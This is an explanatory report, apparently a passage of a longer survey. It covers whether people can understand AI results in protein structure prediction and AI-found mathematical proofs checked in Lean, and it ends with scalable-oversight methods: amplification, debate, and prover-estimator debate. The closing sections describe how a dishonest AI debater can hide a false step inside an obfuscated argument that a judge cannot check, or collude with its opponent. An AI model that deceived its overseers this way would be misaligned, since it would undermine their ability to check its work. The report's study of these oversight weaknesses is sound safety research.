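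Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether four of these models respond when the pocket changes. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it. They replaced all 11 residues in contact with ATP in three ways, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, and finally with residues as unlike the originals as possible.

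All four models left ATP in place after the change to glycine. Phenylalanine should have filled the pocket, but two models still put ATP entirely inside the pocket and the other two kept it nearby. After the third change, the models again placed ATP in the original pocket, sometimes with its atoms overlapping the protein's. In a larger test on 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 left more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly where they were after each kind of change.

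In simulations of the forces between the atoms, the probability that ATP stays bound to CDK2 was 0.61 for the natural pocket and 0.42 for the glycine one, so leaving ATP in the glycine pocket was not clearly a mistake. The probability was 0.00 for the other two pockets, so those predictions were wrong.

Masters and colleagues also changed the molecule by adding methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and weakens its bonds to the protein. The model Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the binding site after the first addition, which they count as the expected response. But in their simulations the glucose still had a 0.81 probability of being bound at that stage, so Chai-1 moved it out too early. The probability fell to 0.06 after the second addition. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out only gradually.

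They trace the failures partly to the input. A protein with 11 altered residues still has the same closest relatives, so a database search returns the same alignment and the same similar structures. This can't be the whole explanation for AlphaFold 3, because the similar structures it receives do not include the bound molecule. It must have learned in training where ATP goes in a protein like CDK2.

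Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, give broader evidence of memorization. They collected 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of four such models and measured how closely each resembled anything in the training data. The models' accuracy rose steadily with this resemblance. Even for unfamiliar complexes, they usually found the right pocket, but they were less reliable at predicting how the molecule sits inside it. A later model, Boltz-2, was trained on almost two more years of data, but the extra data did not seem to help with unfamiliar complexes.

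These results are strong evidence that the models have not learned the physics of how small molecules bind to proteins. They are weaker evidence about how the models fold the protein chain itself, because far more varied examples of protein chains exist. Drug-like molecules rarely appear in many different pockets, and the models did better with common molecules that do.

### Swapping a hairpin for a helix

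Testing a model's outputs can show that it lacks some piece of physics, but not how it reaches a correct answer. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, examined the internal computations of ESMFold, OpenFold (a faithful copy of AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1 (which resembles AlphaFold 3). The main part of each model is a trunk of about 50 processing blocks, which maintains a sequence representation, with a list of numbers for each residue, and a pairwise representation, with a list for each pair of residues. A final module turns these representations into 3D coordinates.

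Lu and colleagues studied two small shapes, the alpha helix and the beta hairpin. In the helix, the protein chain coils like a spring. In the hairpin, it turns sharply and runs back beside itself, so residues some distance apart in the sequence end up facing each other.

Researchers used activation patching to transfer the model's activations for a hairpin in a donor protein to 15 to 20 residues of a target protein, in a region where a turn joined two helices. A patch succeeded if the model then predicted a hairpin there. They also did the reverse, with helices as donors. Patching both of the model's representations in every block succeeded in about 40 per cent of some 10,000 trials.

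To find out when the model determines a protein's shape, the researchers repeated the 4,000 or so successful trials but patched only one representation in one block. Sequence patches worked best in the first block, where they succeeded in about 40 per cent of these trials (about 16 per cent of the original 10,000), and hardly worked at all after the first eight blocks. In ESMFold and OpenFold, pairwise patches began to work around block 25 and peaked near block 35. In Boltz-1 they worked in nearly the whole trunk, so its two stages overlap more.

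### The chemical stage

The early blocks copy information about individual residues into the pairwise representation. After a sequence patch in the first block, the target's pairwise activity became much more like the donor's within about ten blocks. This shift did not occur when Lu and colleagues froze the pathway from the sequence representation to the pairwise one in those blocks.

They then tested whether electric charge was part of what the pathway carried. Some residues are positive and others negative, and opposite charges on facing strands help to stabilise natural hairpins. Lu and colleagues averaged the sequence activity for each group and subtracted:

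charge direction = average for positive residues − average for negative residues

Adding this direction to the model's internal activity for a residue makes the model treat that residue as more positively charged, and subtracting it does the opposite. In about 500 cases per model, researchers used this method to make one helix more positive and its neighbour more negative. All three models began to predict hairpins, mainly when researchers made the change in the early blocks.

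Any large disturbance might break a helix, but random damage would not produce the pattern found in the controls. Giving both strands of a real hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart, as repulsion should, while opposite charges drew helices together. In small proteins, the distance also changed smoothly as the researchers increased the charge beyond a threshold.

The experiment shows that charge can change the models' predictions, but not that it usually determines them. Hydrogen bonds along the backbone are the main force holding a natural hairpin together. Lu and colleagues chose charge in advance, so they can't rank its influence against that of other properties, such as how strongly a residue repels water. The result also doesn't show whether the models learned physics or only a statistical pattern, because a model that had learned only that opposite charges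 often face each other in hairpins would respond in the same way.

### The distance stage

In the late blocks, the pairwise representation becomes something like a map of distances. Lu and colleagues trained linear probes on this representation to predict the distance between two residues. The probes did poorly at the first block, but r² reached about 0.9 in the late blocks of all three models. *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.67 for a similar probe at the end of ESMFold's trunk. The two teams used different proteins and different samples of residue pairs, so the exact figure depends on the test.

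The models also use these distances. When Lu and colleagues shifted the activity for facing residues towards a distance of 5.5 ångströms, which is typical of a hairpin, the models predicted hairpins. They shifted it by 20 times the normal spread along that direction, compared with three times for charge. In a simpler test that needed no probe, they multiplied the whole pairwise representation by a number before the final module. Larger numbers expanded the predicted protein and smaller ones shrank it. Doing the same to the sequence representation had almost no effect.

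Finally, Lu and colleagues calculated fixed linear conversions from OpenFold's and Boltz-1's pairwise numbers to ESMFold's, and patched the converted activity into ESMFold. The success rate peaked at about 15 per cent with OpenFold's activity and 10 per cent with Boltz-1's, compared with 22 per cent with ESMFold's own. The three models, which have different designs and inputs, therefore store much of the same information in forms that a simple conversion can match.

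This makes it less likely that each model has its own way of representing a fold. But all three must output 3D coordinates, and the distances between all pairs of residues determine those coordinates almost completely, so a distance map found late in the network is nearly the answer itself. Finding one shows how the models represent the answer, but not how they compute which residues should be close.

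### Features of ESMFold and the rules of biochemistry

Liu and colleagues searched more widely, without choosing a quantity in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on both representations at five points in ESMFold's trunk, and a language model gave short labels to 8,567 of the resulting features. Among the pairwise features whose labels were clearly about either geometry or sequence, 91 per cent were about geometry, such as the pairing of two strands.

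They also measured what the trunk adds to ESM-2. A probe on ESM-2's activity ranked a touching pair of residues above a non-touching pair 64 per cent of the time, and adding the trunk's features raised this to 95 per cent. The features barely improved predictions about single residues, such as whether a residue is buried inside the protein. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that information about residues comes first and geometry later.

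Liu and colleagues then traced which earlier features influence which later ones, and found that about 73 per cent of these links agreed with textbook biochemistry. One link that agreed runs from a feature for leucine to a feature for residues that are in contact but far apart in the sequence. Leucine tends to lie inside a protein, where such residues meet.

The links that failed the check are the obvious place to look for something new. One runs from a contact within a helix to a feature for valine, although valine tends to disrupt helices. Another runs from a feature for glycine and histidine to one for disulfide bonds, which form only between cysteines. Others connect a local turn to contacts that span the whole protein.

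However, the check is crude, because it only compares words in the labels against a fixed list of rules. No rule connects a turn with a long-range contact, so the check rejects every such link, and Liu and colleagues attribute these rejections to gaps in the list. The rules can also be too loose. Any link from a residue feature about contact to a specific kind of pairwise geometry passes. The 73 per cent would mean more if we knew what share of random label pairs would pass.

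The valine and disulfide links are harder to dismiss. They might reflect a relation that biochemists have missed, a statistical quirk of ESMFold or a wrong label. A link can also mean that one feature suppresses the other, and it would make good chemical sense for a helix feature to suppress a valine feature. When Liu and colleagues removed an earlier feature, the later one changed on average 1.42 times as much as it did after a comparable control disturbance. This supports the links in general, but removal had the larger effect in only 62 per cent of cases, so any single odd link needs its own experiment.

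### How much of a fold this explains

The studies of ESMFold's trunk plausibly suggest that the model first combines chemical information about residues and then computes which residues are close together. Biologists would recognise every quantity in this account. But Lu and colleagues looked for charge and distance because biologists already knew they mattered, and Liu and colleagues used a language model to describe each feature in two to five words, so a feature that no existing term fits would have received the nearest familiar label.

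The outline also covers only a small part of the prediction. Hairpins and helices occupy 12 to 25 residues, while the proteins in the patching experiments had 100 to 400. A whole fold depends on the way many such pieces pack together, often through contacts between distant parts of the chain, and Lu and colleagues have not tested whether the two stages extend to this packing. Six in ten of their full patches failed. The models assigned low confidence to the structures that the successful patches produced, and the researchers could not find sequences that would fold into those structures.

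Explanations based on physics, related sequences and memorization can each be right about part of the process. AlphaFold 2 evaluates nearly correct shapes well, ESM-2 stores the statistics of related sequences, and the newer models have memorized the ways many small molecules bind. Together, these explain much of the models' superhuman accuracy through familiar ideas and an enormous amount of data. They do not yet explain how a model arranges a whole chain, which could still involve a new concept.

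A transfer test would show how much the explanation captures. Researchers could give biologists the named features, the links between them, and sequences that were not in the models' training data, then ask which regions form hairpins and which distant parts of the chain touch. If the biologists did much better than colleagues who had only textbooks and an alignment, they would have learned something from the models that they could apply without running the models.

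## Mathematical proofs that can be checked but not yet understood

Unlike a protein-structure model's prediction, which comes with no steps to check, a mathematical proof consists entirely of steps. In 2026 AI systems proved a series of famous conjectures, and for many of the proofs a computer program confirmed every step. Mathematicians did not immediately understand all of these checked proofs, so breaking a result into checkable steps is not enough for understanding.

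### How Lean checks a proof

Most of these checks used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. In Lean, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A long proof combines many such pieces, and a small program called the kernel checks that they all fit together, from the theorem down to a few basic axioms. Lean accepts only what the kernel has checked, as the Lean developer Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, so readers have to trust the kernel but not the author.

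People must still check that the formal statement means what they intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a badly chosen definition can make a statement trivially true, and the kernel would then accept a proof of a worthless result.

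Some mathematical statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's expert-checked library. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against some errors, such as leaving a group off the list, which would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too loose, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

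A Lean file may also prove something other than the theorem in the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, and Xena counts about 290 that came with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. Someone who understands the written proof may therefore understand an argument that no program has checked.

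The kernel itself can have bugs, and AI agents found several in 2026. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a false proof would have to exploit the same bug in all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent if set theory is. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being told to.

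### Old ideas that nobody had put together

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each interior point has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2n pairs. With spacing 1/5, each interior point has 12 points at that distance, which gives about 6n pairs. Four of the 12 are five squares away along a row or column, and the other eight are three squares away in one direction and four in the other. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above 0 once n is large enough.

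De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, after 80 years. To check a counterexample, a mathematician has to follow one construction and confirm how many unit distances it contains, while a proof would have had to cover every possible arrangement. Such a check can be manageable whether or not the idea behind the construction is new.

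The clearest example of a proof with few new ideas is the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The conjecture, from the 1970s, says that in almost any network one can choose loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. In the network of a cube's corners and edges, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, because each edge borders two faces. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the proof combined methods people had already tried and got slightly further with them. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, found the proof surprisingly short.

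Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggests in the same article that a problem's reputation can keep people from solving it, because experts and students spend less time on problems they believe are hard. In its prompt, OpenAI told the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, let it use up to 64 agents in parallel, and required at least eight hours of work before it gave up. This supports the view that superhuman systems do what experts do, but faster and more persistently, since mathematicians had the necessary methods for years and apparently nobody pursued them far enough.

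Three results concern the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s above 1, it equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Its zeros, the inputs where it equals 0, describe how the primes deviate from their average spacing. A zero with real part β makes the count of primes up to x fluctuate by very roughly x^β. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If it is true, the standard estimate for the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ is correct in about the first half of its 98 digits.

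The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI announced a proof on 6 October, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported 13 days later that experts had worked through it. The proof uses hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would need new ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University thinks that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

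Dunn and Radziwiłł had developed some of the techniques in the proof, which probably helped them read it so quickly. In this report's terms, the proof recombines concepts, and it shows how much recombination can achieve. The case also suggests that people can learn a machine's recombined concepts within weeks when they already know the parts.

### A new idea about the zeros

The August result on the zeta function is harder to classify. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis have real part ½, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, James Maynard of Oxford says the problem needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". He saw no way for the approach to prove the hypothesis itself. Even a result of 100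 per cent would allow exceptions, just as perfect squares exist although nearly 100 per cent of whole numbers up to a large limit are not squares.

According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude combined a recent series of papers by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. Claude built a quadratic form, a formula that gives each direction in a space a positive or negative size. Zeros on the line correspond to positive directions and zeros off it to negative ones. Claude then bounded the number of directions using the form's average size and average squared size.

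A simple inequality of this type shows why such averages help. If a list of numbers has a positive sum A and their squares sum to B, then at least A²/B of the numbers are positive. For 3, 2 and −1, A is 4 and B is 14, so at least 16/14, and therefore at least two, are positive. The two sums give this minimum without anyone having to examine the numbers individually.

Anthropic describes the decisive step as the "courage" to treat the positive and negative directions together. An expert can state that step in one sentence using terms that already existed, so it counts as a recombined concept under the definition test. Maynard's remark is compatible with this, because mathematicians often call a fruitful combination a new idea.

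Claude also searched broadly for the idea. It had tried 650 ideas without success when an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician told it to keep going. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Only two of them developed the key ideas, while 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Speed and the number of copies clearly contributed to the discovery, but they do not explain how the two successful copies recognised a promising approach.

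### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and it also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Alpöge published no paper, because the written version had passed 250,000 pages. He noticed that its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

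The next day the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several independent kernels had accepted the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where Loeffler and Stoll had put it, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody had tailored it to the proof. In ordinary notation it reads:

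for every complex s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the clause about 1 excludes it. A number theorist can check this line and the definition of ζ in an afternoon. Lean's comparison tool takes a file with the trusted statement and a file with the proof, and checks that they concern the same theorem and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

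*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent kernel checked the whole exported proof in about 28 minutes. A person reading a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years. That reader would have confirmed each step but might still not know the main idea. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, four days after the announcement, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". It also quotes Alpöge's comment that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

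### From 17 million lines to an outline

Mathematicians started explaining the proof almost immediately. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages, which in simplified form are:

1. Arithmetic gives a limit. A certain weighted sum over the primes up to x, minus its expected value, stays below x^(½+9ε) over long ranges of x, and one can choose ε as small as one likes.
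2. Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the line would break the limit. A zero with real part 0.7 would make the sum swing up and down by about x^0.7. With ε = 0.01 the limit is x^0.59, which the swings would exceed for large x.
3. Symmetry rules out zeros to the left. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so a zero with real part 0.3 would need a partner with real part 0.7.

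Lean has also checked the last two stages separately, with the limit from the first stage as an assumption. An analyst can understand how these stages work without knowing anything about the first, so people can use this decomposition. Its parts are large enough to have a purpose, unlike single lines of code.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the arithmetic, where the proof uses automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions that carry information about primes, and theta lifts, which move such a form from one group of symmetries to another. The proof chains together about √x of these lifts, which is a thousand when x is a million. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), written with three AI systems, is a 265-page guide for readers trained in classical number theory. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to 13 further assumptions,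 none of which it proves outright. The Lean files prove the theorem completely, so these assumptions are gaps in the explanation rather than in the proof.

The proof has also become much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted one version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein's checks of the compact version found no errors. Reading the compact version at ten seconds a line would take 26 working days instead of 16 years, though its lines may be denser.

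Few long endgame wins have been shortened this way, and the speed with which the proof was shortened suggests that much of its original length was unnecessary. But a shorter proof may still be hard to understand, as Quinlan's chess rules were for experts. The mathematician Jack Thorne lectured on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, so experts could already explain at least part of it 11 days after its release.

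It is too early to tell whether the arithmetic stage contains a new concept. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which sounds like recombination on a very large scale. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems, though this result still depends on three published theorems that Lean has not checked. The extension is some evidence of a reusable idea and passes something like the transfer test, but it may be that Axiom's AI, rather than any person, can apply the idea to new cases. Experts need to know the first stage better before they can apply the definition test.

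### The human-written proof

Press reports at the time also described a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in a draft by Alessandro Masullo. If it were correct, people might understand why the hypothesis is true without understanding Alpöge's proof. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft in *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) on the same day as Alpöge's release, and wrote that Masullo had used no AI. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reading the draft for months and had given extensive feedback. Masullo had hoped to spend a year polishing it before any announcement.

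The 940-page draft is a separate attempt to prove the generalized hypothesis, not a readable version of Alpöge's argument. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Unless someone proves that step independently, the argument is circular.

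The Lean proof is therefore the only established one. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a number theorist's blog post, objects that Vakil's announcement implicitly endorsed the draft and set up a "battle" between humans and machines in the press. The comparison is still useful because it shows that an argument experts can follow may be less reliable than one they can't. A specialist read Masullo's draft for months and thought it looked good, but the draft is not a proof, while the machine proof is correct even though nobody has read all 17 million lines of it.

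### Whether an unintelligible proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should not call the Lean files a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible and shareable so that it gives its readers insight. They point out that a proof lets someone believe a theorem without relying on another person's word, because in principle anyone can check it alone. Through most of history, proving a theorem also required grasping the ideas that make it true. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes. People usually explain that these proofs are still convincing because mathematicians could turn them into complete formal ones, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written formal proofs is a reason to choose a different ideal.

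*When science communicators spread misinformation*, a post by the software engineer behind sunshowers (2026), argues that formal systems separate validity from understanding on purpose. Someone who trusts Lean's logic and the software that implements it has good reason to accept the theorem, no matter how little of the proof they understand. The post responds to a joke by the astrophysicist Angela Collier about a person claiming credit for a 250,000-page proof that nobody could check. Nobody could check that many pages by reading, but a computer running a fast kernel can check the Lean proof in less than an hour.

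Relying on a kernel requires trusting software and hardware, but it requires less trust in particular people than mathematicians usually need, because anyone can run several independently written kernels on their own machine. Mathematicians usually build on theorems outside their field that they have never checked. De Toffoli and Duede accept this practice and say that mathematicians need only be able to check a proof in principle. The Lean proof also meets that standard, since a person could read it in 16 years. Their case therefore has to rest on insight rather than on independence from other people.

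If a proof must provide insight, Alpöge's argument would become a proof if specialists came to understand it next year, even though no line of it had changed. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this because they regard proof as something people do together. But mathematicians would need another word for an argument that establishes a theorem before anyone understands it, and they already use "proof" for that.

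Knowing that a theorem is true is also valuable by itself. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin with the words "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them became unconditional in November, without anyone needing to know why the hypothesis holds. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger for future work, because solving a new problem often takes the ideas in an earlier proof rather than its conclusion.

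Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, accepts machine proofs and wants mathematicians to put more effort into what he calls digesting them. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, he says that proofs are going from scarce to abundant. Journals and prizes reward people for being first, and he thinks they should give more credit for explaining, refereeing and publishing results, and for what he calls canonicalization, in which a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers canonicalization the most valuable part of the process.

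Tao treats digestion as a matter of degree. According to Torres, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from 20 November from most to least digested: a readable proof about Euler's equations for fluids, a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and the Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A scale describes the 2026 results better than a division into proofs and non-proofs, because the Riemann proof is already partly digested and the quasi-Riemann proof was mostly digested within two weeks.

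Researchers may have an incentive to verify proofs before explaining them. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that they now use Lean as a timestamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way others can follow. AI could make explanations easier to produce as well as more necessary, since AI systems helped write most of the guides to the Riemann proof. Tao calls their record at exposition "decidedly mixed" and says they dwell on trivial points and rush through the interesting ones. The mathematician Pavel Etingof and his co-author Slava Gerovitch are more hopeful, and imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-found mathematics into a form people can use.

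Alpöge instead takes the length of his proof as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. McBurnett quotes him as saying that "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, even a careful reader would not find those concepts in the 17 million lines, because Claude proved the theorem without them. Someone would still have to invent the definitions that make the proof short.

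## Oversight when the work breaks into checkable steps

If the first view is right, and a superhuman system does only what experts could do with enough time, a competent person could check each step of its work. But there may be far too many steps, since one minute of an engine's search could take a person 208 days to go through. Two proposals that OpenAI researchers published in 2018 would let a slow judge settle a large question by examining a small part of it.

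### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a large question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of an AI model and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The next round uses copies of the improved model, so the person can take on larger questions.

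One of the five test tasks uses a table that sends each of 64 items to another item. The model must work out where an item ends up after many jumps, but each lookup gives only one jump. To follow 16 jumps, the person asks the model where the item lands after eight, then where that second item lands after eight more. A model that can follow eight jumps can therefore help train one that follows 16, although nobody ever followed 16 jumps one by one.

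The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up real work, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Christiano and his co-authors expect people can, because organisations often outperform individuals and the method works even if a team of copies is only slightly better than one copy.

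Amplification doesn't necessarily give the checker any steps to read. It splits problems into parts only to produce training data, and the finished model may solve a problem differently, perhaps with shortcuts that treat it as a whole, so someone who doubts an answer still needs a way to examine it.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI models by having them debate against themselves in a zero-sum game. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal is based on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

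A board game shows how much work this could save. Suppose every position has 30 legal moves, and White claims to have a forced win within ten moves, counting each side's turn separately. The full tree of possible games has

30¹⁰ ≈ 590 trillion

end positions. A proof of the claim is much smaller. White needs one good move at each of her five turns, but must have an answer to all 30 of Black's moves at each of his, so the proof contains

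30⁵ = 24.3 million

end positions. In a debate, White and Black play one game, and the judge sees a single line of ten moves. At five seconds a position, the full tree would take a person about 94 million years, the proof nearly four years and the debate less than a minute.

That line is enough only if the judge can recognise who has won at the end and neither player can cheat about the moves. Both players must also be trying to win, because two cooperating players could show the judge any line they liked.

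The hardest condition to meet is that Black can find an escape if one exists. Suppose White's claim is false, but Black has only one move that works at each of his five turns. If he finds it 90 per cent of the time, he finds all five in 59 per cent of games, and White's false claim can go unrefuted in the other 41 per cent. If he finds it 99 per cent of the time, the false claim goes unrefuted in only about 5 per cent. Repeating the debate helps if Black's mistakes are random, but not if both players share a blind spot, as two copies of KataGo would with a loop of stones.

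Debate can also work on questions that aren't games. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob makes her divide the total between the two halves of the range. She correctly gives 15 up to 50, but her 11 above 50 is one too many, so Bob challenges the upper half. After about seven halvings they are arguing over whether 91 is prime, and the judge only has to check that it is 7 times 13. For the primes up to a billion, 30 halvings would be enough.

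Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect players and a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge instead checks a solution from a single model, the judge can settle only questions in NP, where a correct solution is quick to verify.

The judge doesn't always need to understand the subject. In a debate about a long proof in unfamiliar mathematics, both sides might agree that every object of a certain kind is unique and that a particular object is of that kind. If they then disagree about whether that object is unique, the judge can settle the dispute, because the answer follows from the two agreed claims whatever the objects are.

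Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to a judge that could not see the rest of the image. The judge, a small neural network, recognised 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the debates. It won only 74.4 per cent when the dishonest program did not have to name its digit in advance and could change its answer to fit the pixels already revealed. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them, which made honesty easier to defend than it would be in a verbal argument.

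### Errors that nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob knows the correct count for every range, and for very large numbers nobody has a quick way to find it. The PSPACE result likewise assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that dropping this assumption caused trouble in practice, when people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics than they did.

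The researchers could fix some of the problems they found. For example, dishonest debaters would use an ambiguous word and later change its meaning, so they designed a rule that lets an opponent question a saved copy of the debater from the earlier round. They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that at least one step must be false, but neither can work out which.

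Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She says that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, apart from itself. Bob can quickly test the number and find that it is not prime, so he knows that one of her statements is false. To tell which, he would need to know roughly how large the factors are, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because searching for factors is a suspicious way to show that a number is prime. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

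They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, has a 50 per cent chance of being true. She then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. Otherwise, the first is false. Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether A is true. Alice can then defend each assertion in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four assertions, only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and still only one is false. A judge who checked 100 at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

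An honest argument can look almost the same, with a thousand true steps and a dishonest opponent who insists that there must be an error somewhere. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not change the conclusion. Amplification faces a similar problem when someone splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

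So even if the first view is right and every step is simple enough for a person to check, a false step may remain hidden among the true ones. This problem also makes concepts matter to oversight in a way that speed does not. An expert often reaches an answer through a short line of reasoning that relies on concepts learned from experience. To convince someone without those concepts, the expert has to give a much longer argument with a different structure, and may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it.

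One way to avoid obfuscation is to have the debaters write out the whole argument, so that any false step can be found. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates of this kind in which an honest side with limited computing power can win even if its opponent has far more. But someone has to produce the full argument. In the board game, that would mean writing out the proof with its 24 million end positions, even if the judge looked at only a few.

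### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second debater has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He only gives a probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his probability is too low or too high. If the judge can decide that subclaim directly, her reward is

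direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)

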